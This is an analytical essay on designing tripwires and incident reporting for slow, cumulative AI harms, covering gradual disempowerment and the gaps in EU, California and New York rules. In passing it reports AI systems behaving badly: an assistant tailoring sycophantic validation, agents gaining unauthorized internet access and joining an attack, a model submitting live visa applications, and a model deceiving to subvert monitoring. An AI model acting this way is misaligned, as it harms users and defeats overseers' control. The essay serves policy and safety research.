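# Designing tripwires for slow, cumulative AI harms

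## What slow, cumulative AI harm is and what a tripwire must do

Cumulative AI harm builds up through many small effects of AI use, none of which would count as a serious incident on its own. A tripwire is meant to catch this harm early. It consists of a repeatedly measured indicator, a rule for when the readings raise an alarm, and a response agreed in advance. Conservation managers, drug regulators and financial supervisors use similar tripwires. AI companies do too, but mainly to detect dangerous capabilities in individual models rather than cumulative harm.

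*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a small example of the harm. Someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing prohibited, so a reviewer who saw only that reply would pass it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account, picks up which explanations the person accepts, and tailors its reassurance to fit. If there is harm, it comes from the exchange as a whole, because the person may find it harder each week to consider that the other party had a point.

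The example is illustrative and doesn't describe any particular product, but there is some evidence for parts of it. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated conversation with a sycophantic assistant, one that agrees too readily, changed how people sought advice and left them less satisfied with real-world company. This is a private harm when it happens to one user, but even a slight shift of this kind across a hundred million users would affect society, without anyone misusing the assistant. Such cases fall under what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy and which it lists alongside misuse and malfunctions.

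### Four shapes of accumulation

Small effects can pile up in different ways, and the way they pile up decides what warning there will be.

The simplest way for harm to accumulate is by steady addition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares slow AI harm to greenhouse gases, where minor emissions add up to a significant total. If one AI-written page in a hundred carries an error that nobody corrects, the stock of errors grows in proportion to the number of pages, so halving the use would halve the growth.

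Compounding leaves less room for error because the effect strengthens its own cause. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a loop in which disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more open to disinformation. Bales finds such loops most worrying when the amplification fades slowly or not at all from one cycle to the next. The suspicious user may also be in a loop, in which agreeable replies bring the person back with more sensitive details, and those details allow closer tailoring. Li and colleagues call this a mechanism to test, and no study they cite establishes the full loop.

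Harm can also accumulate as lost resilience, the capacity to recover from shocks. Decades of overfishing and nutrient runoff weakened coral reefs in the Caribbean, though they still looked like reefs. Then a disease killed most of the sea urchins that grazed on algae, and within a year or two algae had taken over. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* describes the general pattern, in which what an ecosystem provides stays fairly stable as pressure mounts, then changes suddenly once the pressure passes a threshold. Bales argues that AI could erode the resilience of societies in several ways. Inequality might undermine the social contract. A run of AI-enabled attacks might exhaust institutions, as Covid at its peaks left the British health system little spare capacity. Wealthy people, insulated from the damage, might see no reason to act on it, and unreliable information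 might make it harder to agree on any remedy. These effects might not cause a measurable loss until something else goes wrong.

The remaining shape is lock-in, where each year of delay makes the harm harder to reverse. On a reef, for example, algae that have become dominant keep coral from returning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economic version called anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill before AI has taken it over, because they expect that it will. After ten years of this, a society that changed its mind would have few people trained in the skill.

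Lost resilience and lock-in are structural harms. They change how a system responds to trouble, while addition and compounding change how much trouble there is. Real processes combine all four, and the most serious arguments about slow AI harm depend on that combination.

### From small harms to catastrophe

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a series of lower-severity AI disruptions gradually weakens society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Many ordinary systems each disturb a few sectors, and the disturbances combine and amplify one another. She contrasts this with the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. In that picture, one dominant, superintelligent system pursues a carelessly chosen goal and seizes what it needs. Its effects reach everywhere at once, and humanity loses everything in a short time.

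Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public argument almost impossible, household devices are insecure, and surveillance is routine. People have lived with these conditions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Because markets are already fragile and nobody trusts official information, the failures spread and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have withstood the blackouts. The scenario is a thought experiment and comes without probabilities, but however likely it is, investigators who studied only the cyberattack would miss most of the cause.

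Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome with no triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because they need people. People exert some control explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. More of their control is implicit, because employers need workers, treasuries need taxpayers, and a government that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who might refuse. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work, people are no longer needed and lose much of this control. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

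According to the paper, one societal system may not hold another in check, because influence between them follows money and power. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asked.

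Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of disempowerment, which they call relative disempowerment, and it is the most awkward part of their argument for anyone designing a monitor. People stay well off, and perhaps grow richer, but still lose influence. GDP rises and crime falls, so a government watching its usual statistics would have no reason for concern.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, links this large process to the small one in the opening example. At the individual level, it considers whether relying on an assistant distorts someone's picture of reality or leads to value judgments that are not authentically their own. Human-AI teams with that flaw might still outcompete people working alone. If they did, a growing share of economically and culturally important work would come from people whose judgment had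 drifted.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out society. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues use feedback only where it makes matters worse, and depict people sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organized for and against them, and sometimes reversed the trend. Fear of advanced AI could set off major conflict before the AI arrives. This seems right as a criticism of forecasting by extrapolation, but a little unfair to the two accounts. Kasirzadeh's schematic curve includes local recoveries, and her open questions include when negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues ask outright whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because the same pressures would weaken the institutions people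 would coordinate through. The two sides disagree, without measurements on either side, about how early and how strongly people would resist, and a tripwire is in effect an attempt to make that resistance come earlier.

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can still have reason to want a tripwire, because some AI harms accumulate and some of those become harder to undo with time.

### Why such harm is hard to see

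Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, which occurs because safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. An evaluator makes this mistake by sampling a system's replies, finding nothing unacceptable, and concluding that the system is safe for sustained use. The sample supports a claim about the replies but provides little evidence of what a year of them does to a person.

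They give three reasons why accumulating harm escapes notice. The first is salience. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of willingness to hear other views leaves nothing similar to inspect. The second is attribution. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score, but researchers studying slow change have to choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and how much variation to treat as normal. Averages can also mislead. Li and colleagues point to research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

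Together, these explain why a low-severity harm can continue across a large population without ever producing an incident that somebody would report.

The same paper cautions that repeated use is not itself evidence of harm, because people also return to things that help them. Studies of AI companions report that loneliness eased temporarily after use. In a four-week randomized study by Fang and colleagues, the assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the researchers had not randomized the amount of use, so heavier use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. A tripwire based on rising usage alone would flag helpful products as well as harmful ones, so an assessor has to name the adverse outcome and show how it relates to AI use before calling a change harmful.

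A broader objection, which Kasirzadeh raises against her own accumulative hypothesis, is that the combined effect of many small disruptions is so complex that tracking and predicting it may be impractical or impossible. The hypothesis would then be of little use for managing risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because a model that accounts for the links between sectors can guide more targeted monitoring of critical thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of destabilization. She argues that the simpler account of a runaway superintelligence neglects how AI and society interact.

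That answers about half of the objection, because it says what monitors should look for if tracking is possible but leaves open whether it is. Kasirzadeh sets no thresholds and defers the question of their value to other work. She names no early-warning signals and says that quantifying accumulated risk will need new methods. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures of human influence but likewise list the location of the tipping points as a research question. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap in its own field. It says that people might lose control over military systems in steps too subtle to detect before they have ceded their authority, and that gradual disempowerment still lacks the formal definition needed to detect it with time-series methods.

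However, a tripwire needs only one measurable quantity with a known connection to one harm, not a model of society. Conservation managers use such quantities to manage ecosystems they only partly understand.

### The parts of a tripwire

*Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management* (NSW Department of Planning and Environment, 2022) is a manual for people who look after endangered plants and animals in New South Wales, Australia. In one hypothetical case, managers regularly count a population that starts at 1,000 individuals. If the count drops below 800, they begin additional measures they chose before any decline began, such as pest control over a wider area. The count is the indicator, the 800 threshold is the rule, and the pest control is the response.

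Each part fails without the others. Without a rule, a count only gives managers data to discuss while the population shrinks. The manual calls for numerical rules because a word like "substantial" invites an argument when there is least time for one. With a rule but no set response, managers only learn that there is a problem. Cook, de Bie and colleagues, in *Decision triggers are a critical part of evidence-based conservation*, use the term "decision trigger" for the same idea, a critical threshold that prompts action when the system crosses it.

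The word "tripwire" is already used in AI safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses "tripwire capabilities" for levels of ability beyond which developers must halt development or deployment until they have effective protections. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how one such commitment worked in practice. In April 2026 OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5, which completed a demanding cyberattack exercise in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High under its own framework, added safeguards and restricted some access through a Trusted Access program. That same month Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no protocol, because a tripwire detects only what its designers chose to monitor and Anthropic had no threshold for cyber capability.

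Capability tripwires test a model that stays fixed during the test, but cumulative harm occurs in a population of users and institutions that keeps changing. The assistant in the opening example could score the same on every test for a year while the people who rely on it changed.

Rules for monitoring a population are of three kinds. A level trigger goes off when an indicator crosses a fixed value, like the count of 800. A trend alarm goes off when evidence of a sustained change has accumulated, even if every reading is still acceptable. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, so a rule attached to it can go off earlier. The New South Wales manual suggests watching for outbreaks of invasive species, which often precede the decline of the native species.

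### False alarms, missed alarms and time

Any such rule can trigger when the harm is not developing (a false alarm) or fail to trigger when it is (a missed alarm). Making a rule more sensitive reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, which add up quickly when a regulator tracks many indicators. If a regulator checks 50 indicators monthly and accepts a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per reading, it can expect about six false alarms a year from 600 readings. Each one uses up staff time and some of the regulator's credibility.

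How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed detection would allow. The New South Wales manual tells managers to accept more false alarms when a species is already in poor condition. By the same reasoning, a monitor for a harm that locks in should be more sensitive than one for a harm that people can reverse next year. The acceptable number also depends on how much damage the response would do if the alarm were false. Inviting a user to consider another explanation would do little, whereas withdrawing a service from people who benefit from it may do a good deal.

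An alarm can also be correct but come too late to be useful. The harm limit is the level of harm that the regime exists to prevent, and lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment harm reaches that limit. Response time is the time people need to confirm the alarm, decide, act and see the effect. If lead time does not exceed response time, people cannot respond in time to keep harm below the limit.

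A hypothetical example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the harm limit is 40 on some scale, the trigger is 20, and a response takes six years: one to confirm the alarm, two to pass a rule, one to put it into force and two for it to work. If the indicator rises by 2 points a year, the trigger gives ten years' warning, which is more than enough. If it grows by 20 percent a year, it doubles in under four years and reaches the harm limit more than two years before the response takes effect. To leave six years, the trigger would have to be set at about 13, where a reading might look like ordinary variation. Infrequent readings shorten the warning further, since an annual survey can take most of a year to detect that the indicator has crossed the trigger.

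The four shapes of harm therefore place different demands on a tripwire. Steady addition is the easy case, and a fixed trigger may be enough. Compounding shortens lead time, so a trigger that suits today's growth can be too late for next year's. When resilience erodes, a direct measure of harm may stay flat until the collapse, so the monitor has to track something else. Lock-in instead lengthens response time, because the longer people wait, the more there is to undo.

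Conservation managers plan for such delays. The manual tells them to allow for the time an intervention takes to prepare and for any further decline before it works. For slow measures such as captive breeding, it recommends a separate, earlier trigger that only starts the preparations.

Even a sound warning can fail if the available remedy is slow. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) summarizes a study in which Biggs, Carpenter and Brock used a model of a fishery to ask how late managers could act and still prevent an abrupt, lasting shift. If the cause was fishing pressure, managers could wait until the shift was under way, because they can cut fishing quickly, but if they had to restore shoreline habitat, they needed to begin well before the shift. The warning signs rose sharply only once the shift had started, which left time to cut fishing but was usually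 too late for habitat restoration to work. This result comes from one model fishery, but AI policy also has both fast and slow remedies. A company can change an assistant's memory settings in days, but rebuilding a profession that has stopped training newcomers takes years, so a tripwire meant to protect the profession has to trigger while it still looks healthy.

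## Why incident reporting misses harm that accumulates

Governments and researchers learn about much AI harm from incident reports. A company or a member of the public notices a problem and reports it to an authority or a database, where someone decides whether it needs action. This suits sudden, serious events, but cumulative harm usually goes unreported. In California and New York, for instance, a report has to include the date of the incident, and no single date applies when a user grows a little more suspicious of other people each week.

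### What counts as an incident

There is no settled definition of an AI incident. The OECD, which has tried to write one, found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether anyone must have come to harm (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The OECD also has a separate category for hazards, meaning harm that might happen in the future. Slow harm fits neither category well, because it is already happening but has no event that anyone could record. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission wants its incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework where possible, so the problem may spread.

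The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, had reached entry 1697 by September 2026. In one recent entry, an AI system that transcribes medical appointments reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record. That is a specific error in one person's record. If such systems made medical notes slightly less reliable across a whole country, no single appointment would stand out as an incident to report. The database can hold broader entries, such as entry 1253, on psychological harm among chatbot users, but someone has to notice the pattern first and write it up as though it were an event.

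The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the harm in each of the database's entries, has the same limit. It rates 13 types of harm, including psychological harm and epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe), on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* says that the scale "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", and gives labor displacement as an example. Counting the entries would not solve this problem, because people submit reports voluntarily, so news coverage as well as harm can raise the count.

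### The European duty to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services, to report any "serious incident" to national authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance on this duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

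The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if the incident may have caused a death and to two days for a "widespread infringement", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A provider whose users have grown lonelier over two years has no obvious day on which it became aware of this, and it may never establish a causal link in any one case.

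The rule on widespread infringements comes closest to covering cumulative harm. It covers conduct that has harmed, or is likely to harm, "the collective interests of individuals", so it can apply even if no one person is badly hurt. But the conduct must break EU law that protects individuals, and an assistant that is slightly too agreeable may not break any such law.

Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details and lists large-scale manipulation as one of four high-risk domains, so the EU recognizes at least one kind of slow harm as a risk to manage. However, Gomez and colleagues find nothing in the AI Act that puts pattern detection into practice, which means that many small effects do not add up to a reportable incident.

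It is also unclear when some of these duties start. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists serious-incident reporting as in force since August 2, 2026. But according to the law firm Cobalt, an amending regulation entered into force on July 27. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is uncertain how much anyone has to report in the meantime.

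The same amendment could make slow harm a little easier to spot. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports. One office with reports from the whole EU would have a better chance of noticing a pattern than 27 countries' authorities working separately.

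### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

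- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

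The law requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it if even one person is injured. The law's much larger figures, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, define a catastrophic risk, not the threshold for reporting.

Gomez and colleagues treat the figures as trigger points, and they quote the definition of an incident from the law's whistleblower section. That definition covers theft of model weights even when it only damages property, but the definition that governs reporting does not. The reporting duty is therefore narrower than they suggest, which strengthens their criticism of it.

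The deaths or damage must arise "from a single incident", so harm that accumulates over many incidents doesn't count. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If ten million people each lost $1,000 through slightly worse advice, they would lose $10 billion in total, and no developer would have to report it.

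The law's reporting and review requirements don't fill this gap. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish aggregated information each year, but only about critical safety incidents, so the totals leave out smaller cases. Another department must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but not its definition of "critical safety incident".

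New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same four kinds of incident and the same single-incident wording. But developers must report sooner, within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). Illinois has a comparable framework, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

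In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized internet access, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A gradual decline in users' judgment would fall much further short of the reporting threshold than that attack did.

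### Ten incidents and eight gates

Gomez and colleagues designed their own set of criteria to test whether better criteria could catch slow harm. They started with 27 candidates from AI regulation and from established systems in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight. Incidents go through the eight in order. They are escalated if they need international coordination, lead to an alert if other countries should know about them or may need support, and are otherwise discarded.

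At the first gate, the assessor judges whether AI was a cause and how confident they are in that judgment. The second gate removes cases that existing law exempts, such as military uses. The third is a short list of emergencies that lead to immediate escalation without proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. At the fourth, the assessor checks for earlier incidents with the same root cause within a set period and treats any matches as one incident with the new case. At the fifth, the assessor identifies the type of harm and whether it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic). The remaining gates cover whether containment requires several countries, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss exposed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

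The researchers then applied the framework's gates to ten cases. For each case, they asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available to the developer.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | On the list of emergencies |
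| Non-consensual sexualized images from Grok | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Exposed user database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Wider warning sign, but no severe harm |
| Alleged plot to make ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
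| Military AI for selecting targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities before a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause of the attack |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
| Russian propaganda sites that seed AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |

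The framework worked reliably for sudden, severe events where AI had an identifiable role. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder because each was made up of many small effects.

In the Grok case, thousands of uncoordinated users had the chatbot make sexualized images of people, including minors, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues, citing the organization AI Forensics, put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. They would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, but a day at the peak rate would produce about 160,000 images.

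The psychological case rests on an estimate that OpenAI published in October 2025. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That implies about 700 million weekly users, and any group that large would include many people in crisis. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether the person would have been well without it.

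Both cases ended in escalation once the fourth gate had grouped the small effects. But when the researchers scored them against the scale's numerical descriptions, neither reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine these scores. The severity gate requires level 4, so an assessor who followed the scale strictly would not have let either case through. Gomez and colleagues do not explain how the cases passed, though they note that regulators clearly treated the harm as severe. The result is good evidence that assessors need to group small incidents, but it does little to show that grouping is enough.

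The researchers acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every kind of AI risk, and that other assessors might have made different judgment calls. All ten cases were already public, so the test can't show how many slow harms go unnoticed. It also included no ordinary, harmless patterns of use, so it can't measure the false alarm rate.

### Why current rules miss slow harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed harm. One is that most rules require reporting only after harm is confirmed. California's law moved in this direction during drafting, when amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In public health, by contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would copy this approach where there is little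 time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. It would do less for cumulative harm, where there may be years to intervene but no single case that clearly warrants a report.

Assessors also judge incidents one at a time, so each of the Grok images could look minor. Rules may contain legal tests that nobody can apply in practice. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out what a breach would look like in a developer's data. California's thresholds are clear but high. A cyber breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall well short of them, and the psychological harm would not count as bodily injury.

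The last of the four, and the main problem for cumulative harm, is the use of event-based rules for harms that are not events.

According to the paper, these failures share a structure in which triggers depend on definitions and definitions depend on data. If nobody measures emotional dependence, for example, nobody can say what a severe case looks like. The severity scale then has no description that fits, so assessors can't give it a high score, and no trigger that relies on the score will go off. Much the same happened with the two cumulative cases that stayed at level 3. Legislators who write the trigger first may produce a law that looks complete but can't work for such harms.

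The order is probably less strict than this suggests. The researchers' own repair plan starts with definitions and then collects data, which makes sense because people need to know roughly what they are looking for before they can measure it.

### Harm with no beginning or end

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing, low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear start, no end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples are psychological harm from AI use, cumulative manipulation and the gradual erosion of reliable information.

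An event-based rule either triggers constantly on an ongoing condition or never triggers, so the regulator cannot use it to see whether the problem is getting worse. Suppose a rule requires a report in any week when more than 100,000 users show signs of crisis. If 500,000 users did so every week, the developer would file 52 reports a year, and the regulator would learn nothing new after the first. If the rule instead applied to individual conversations, and none was serious enough to qualify, the developer would file nothing, even if the number of users in crisis rose to a million.

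The researchers' own framework has the same flaw. It includes gates for harm that spreads across borders, and a harm that affects users worldwide always meets them. They conclude that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm.

How troubling conversations are distributed among users matters because the same content can harm some people much more than others. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion is more dangerous for a user who already has psychosis. If more of the troubling conversations involved teenagers, the harm could grow even if the total number stayed the same. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but existing severity scales don't adjust for who is affected.

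### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers one fix by requiring banks and other financial firms to combine technology incidents that have the same root cause. If one faulty update caused ten short payment outages, for example, the bank would assess them as one larger incident. DORA's thresholds are also lower and more varied than California's. They include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact above €100,000.

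This approach suits the Grok case because the images can be counted and one feature of one product made all of them. It works less well for conversations with an assistant, because nobody records each slightly unhelpful reply as an incident, so there are no incidents to combine. Gomez and colleagues could treat the psychological harm as a cluster only because OpenAI had already counted the users at risk.

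Grouping incidents therefore works best when harm accumulates by simple addition and leaves a record. It is of little use for lock-in, because a firm that stops training junior staff in the expectation that AI will replace them has made an ordinary business decision, which no incident database would include. Grouping incidents into six-month windows would also divide a ten-year process into 20 periods, each of which might look normal. If several companies' assistants have the same effect, someone has to match incidents across all of those companies, which the researchers accept is harder than matching them within one.

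### Monitoring against a tolerance

The other repair doesn't need incidents. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI regulators treat standing conditions similarly, in three steps.

The first step is to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI has counted users with signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could undermine a user's judgment. The two categories overlap, but nobody can add the results together or use one to check the other. Under international banking rules, monitoring losses against a tolerance likewise became possible only after banks had agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently.

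The next step is continuous measurement. Companies currently publish occasional snapshots, and regulators can't tell from a single figure of 0.07 percent whether the problem is growing or how much it normally varies from week to week. They need continuous data before they can set the tolerances. They might then require a report when a harm rises suddenly above its baseline, keeps increasing over a set period, or crosses a level fixed for that harm.

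This fits cumulative harm much better than any of the current laws, but no AI framework has adopted it yet. The researchers also concede that too few AI incidents have been recorded for a meaningful baseline, and that building one will take sustained data collection, probably across several developers. Statistical tests can detect a rise in reports only once reports are coming in regularly.

The comparison with fraud also makes distress seem a little easier to measure than it is. A fraudulent payment has an exact value, which is the loss itself, and usually a victim who complains. But anyone measuring distress has to infer it from what users type, which is only a sign of the harm, and the estimate can change because the company updated its detection method or attracted younger users.

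A baseline can also make existing harm look acceptable. If regulators had used OpenAI's estimate as the baseline, 500,000 people a week would have counted as normal, and only an increase would have raised an alarm. A possible remedy comes from the Bank of England, which requires firms to set an "impact tolerance", the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Setting one requires judging how much harm is acceptable rather than how much is usual. Gomez and colleagues present the two practices together, but they serve different purposes, and a monitor for AI would need both.

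### Who holds the data

Both repairs depend on information that AI companies hold. For most types of incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the early signs, and they have the least reason to report them. Outsiders who could judge the harm don't see what led to it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They therefore argue for mandatory reporting, and warn that without agreed rules each company will in effect choose its own baseline.

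Access to company data would still leave large gaps. A developer can see what a user types but not whether that person has stopped seeing friends. Developers know even less about how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should extend to everyone involved in putting a model into use. It adds that no standards exist yet for AI incidents, so greater transparency may not produce reliable information.

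People outside the companies are sometimes better placed to find the harm. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the stress test, and Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated claims from the network of propaganda websites 33 percent of the time. This kind of evidence is particularly useful because collecting it needed no company's permission, and an auditor could repeat the test every month.

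### What changed in autumn 2026

Incident reporting in the United States expanded quickly after the Hugging Face attack and several similar disclosures. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the voluntary practices that three federal agencies published soon afterwards for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

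The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses and set up channels for sharing information about them. The agencies no longer require waiting for confirmed harm for this class of event.

This kind of reporting captures little cumulative harm. An assistant that is too agreeable has usually done what its user asked, so there is no uninstructed action to report, and the effects appear in everyday use rather than in training or evaluation. Near misses collected over time might reveal patterns, as Hoefer hopes, but those patterns would show how control fails rather than how harm accumulates.

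Proposals for reform have a similar focus. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations, including mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. None is about cumulative harm. One recommendation would specify what data developers must preserve, which could help researchers reconstruct a baseline later if the requirement covered ordinary use as well as incidents.

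New York's law leaves the most room for reporting on more than incidents. From 2028, the office that receives incident reports must publish a yearly report with any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already works in a field where tolerance monitoring is familiar. The office could use the report to track standing conditions, but the law's reporting section doesn't require developers to give it the figures.

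## Choosing what to measure and fixing a baseline

Even if companies handed over all their data, a regulator would still have to decide what to measure. Logs don't directly record harms such as worse judgment or lost trust, so the regulator needs something observable that rises and falls with the harm. Measuring a diffuse harm takes five steps: name the adverse outcome, choose an observable proxy, sample it, check the measurement, and record how much the readings vary when nothing is wrong.

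### From a worry to a measure

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for evaluating AI in the places where people use it, recommends starting from a concern when choosing an indicator. This is harder than using whatever a company already logs, such as time spent chatting. In the paper's illustration, a school is considering a classroom chatbot, and teachers and school leaders say they worry about over-reliance. Evaluators turn this worry into a testable statement, that teachers and students might defer their own decisions and judgments to the chatbot. They then look for behavior that would show it, such as teachers changing how they review the chatbot's material, and only then choose a metric.

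The classroom example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that the procedure produces better indicators. But the order makes sense. More time chatting could be good or bad, whereas a fall in the share of chatbot-written lessons that teachers correct has a fairly clear meaning, provided the lessons haven't improved.

The same steps apply to the user who keeps asking an assistant whether other people can be trusted. The adverse outcome is that the user becomes less able to consider that someone else might be right. One possible stand-in is the share of conversations in which the assistant confirms a user's theory about another person's motives without questioning it.

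### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, is the largest public attempt to measure something like this. It covers three forms of disempowerment: distorted beliefs, value judgments that aren't the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values.

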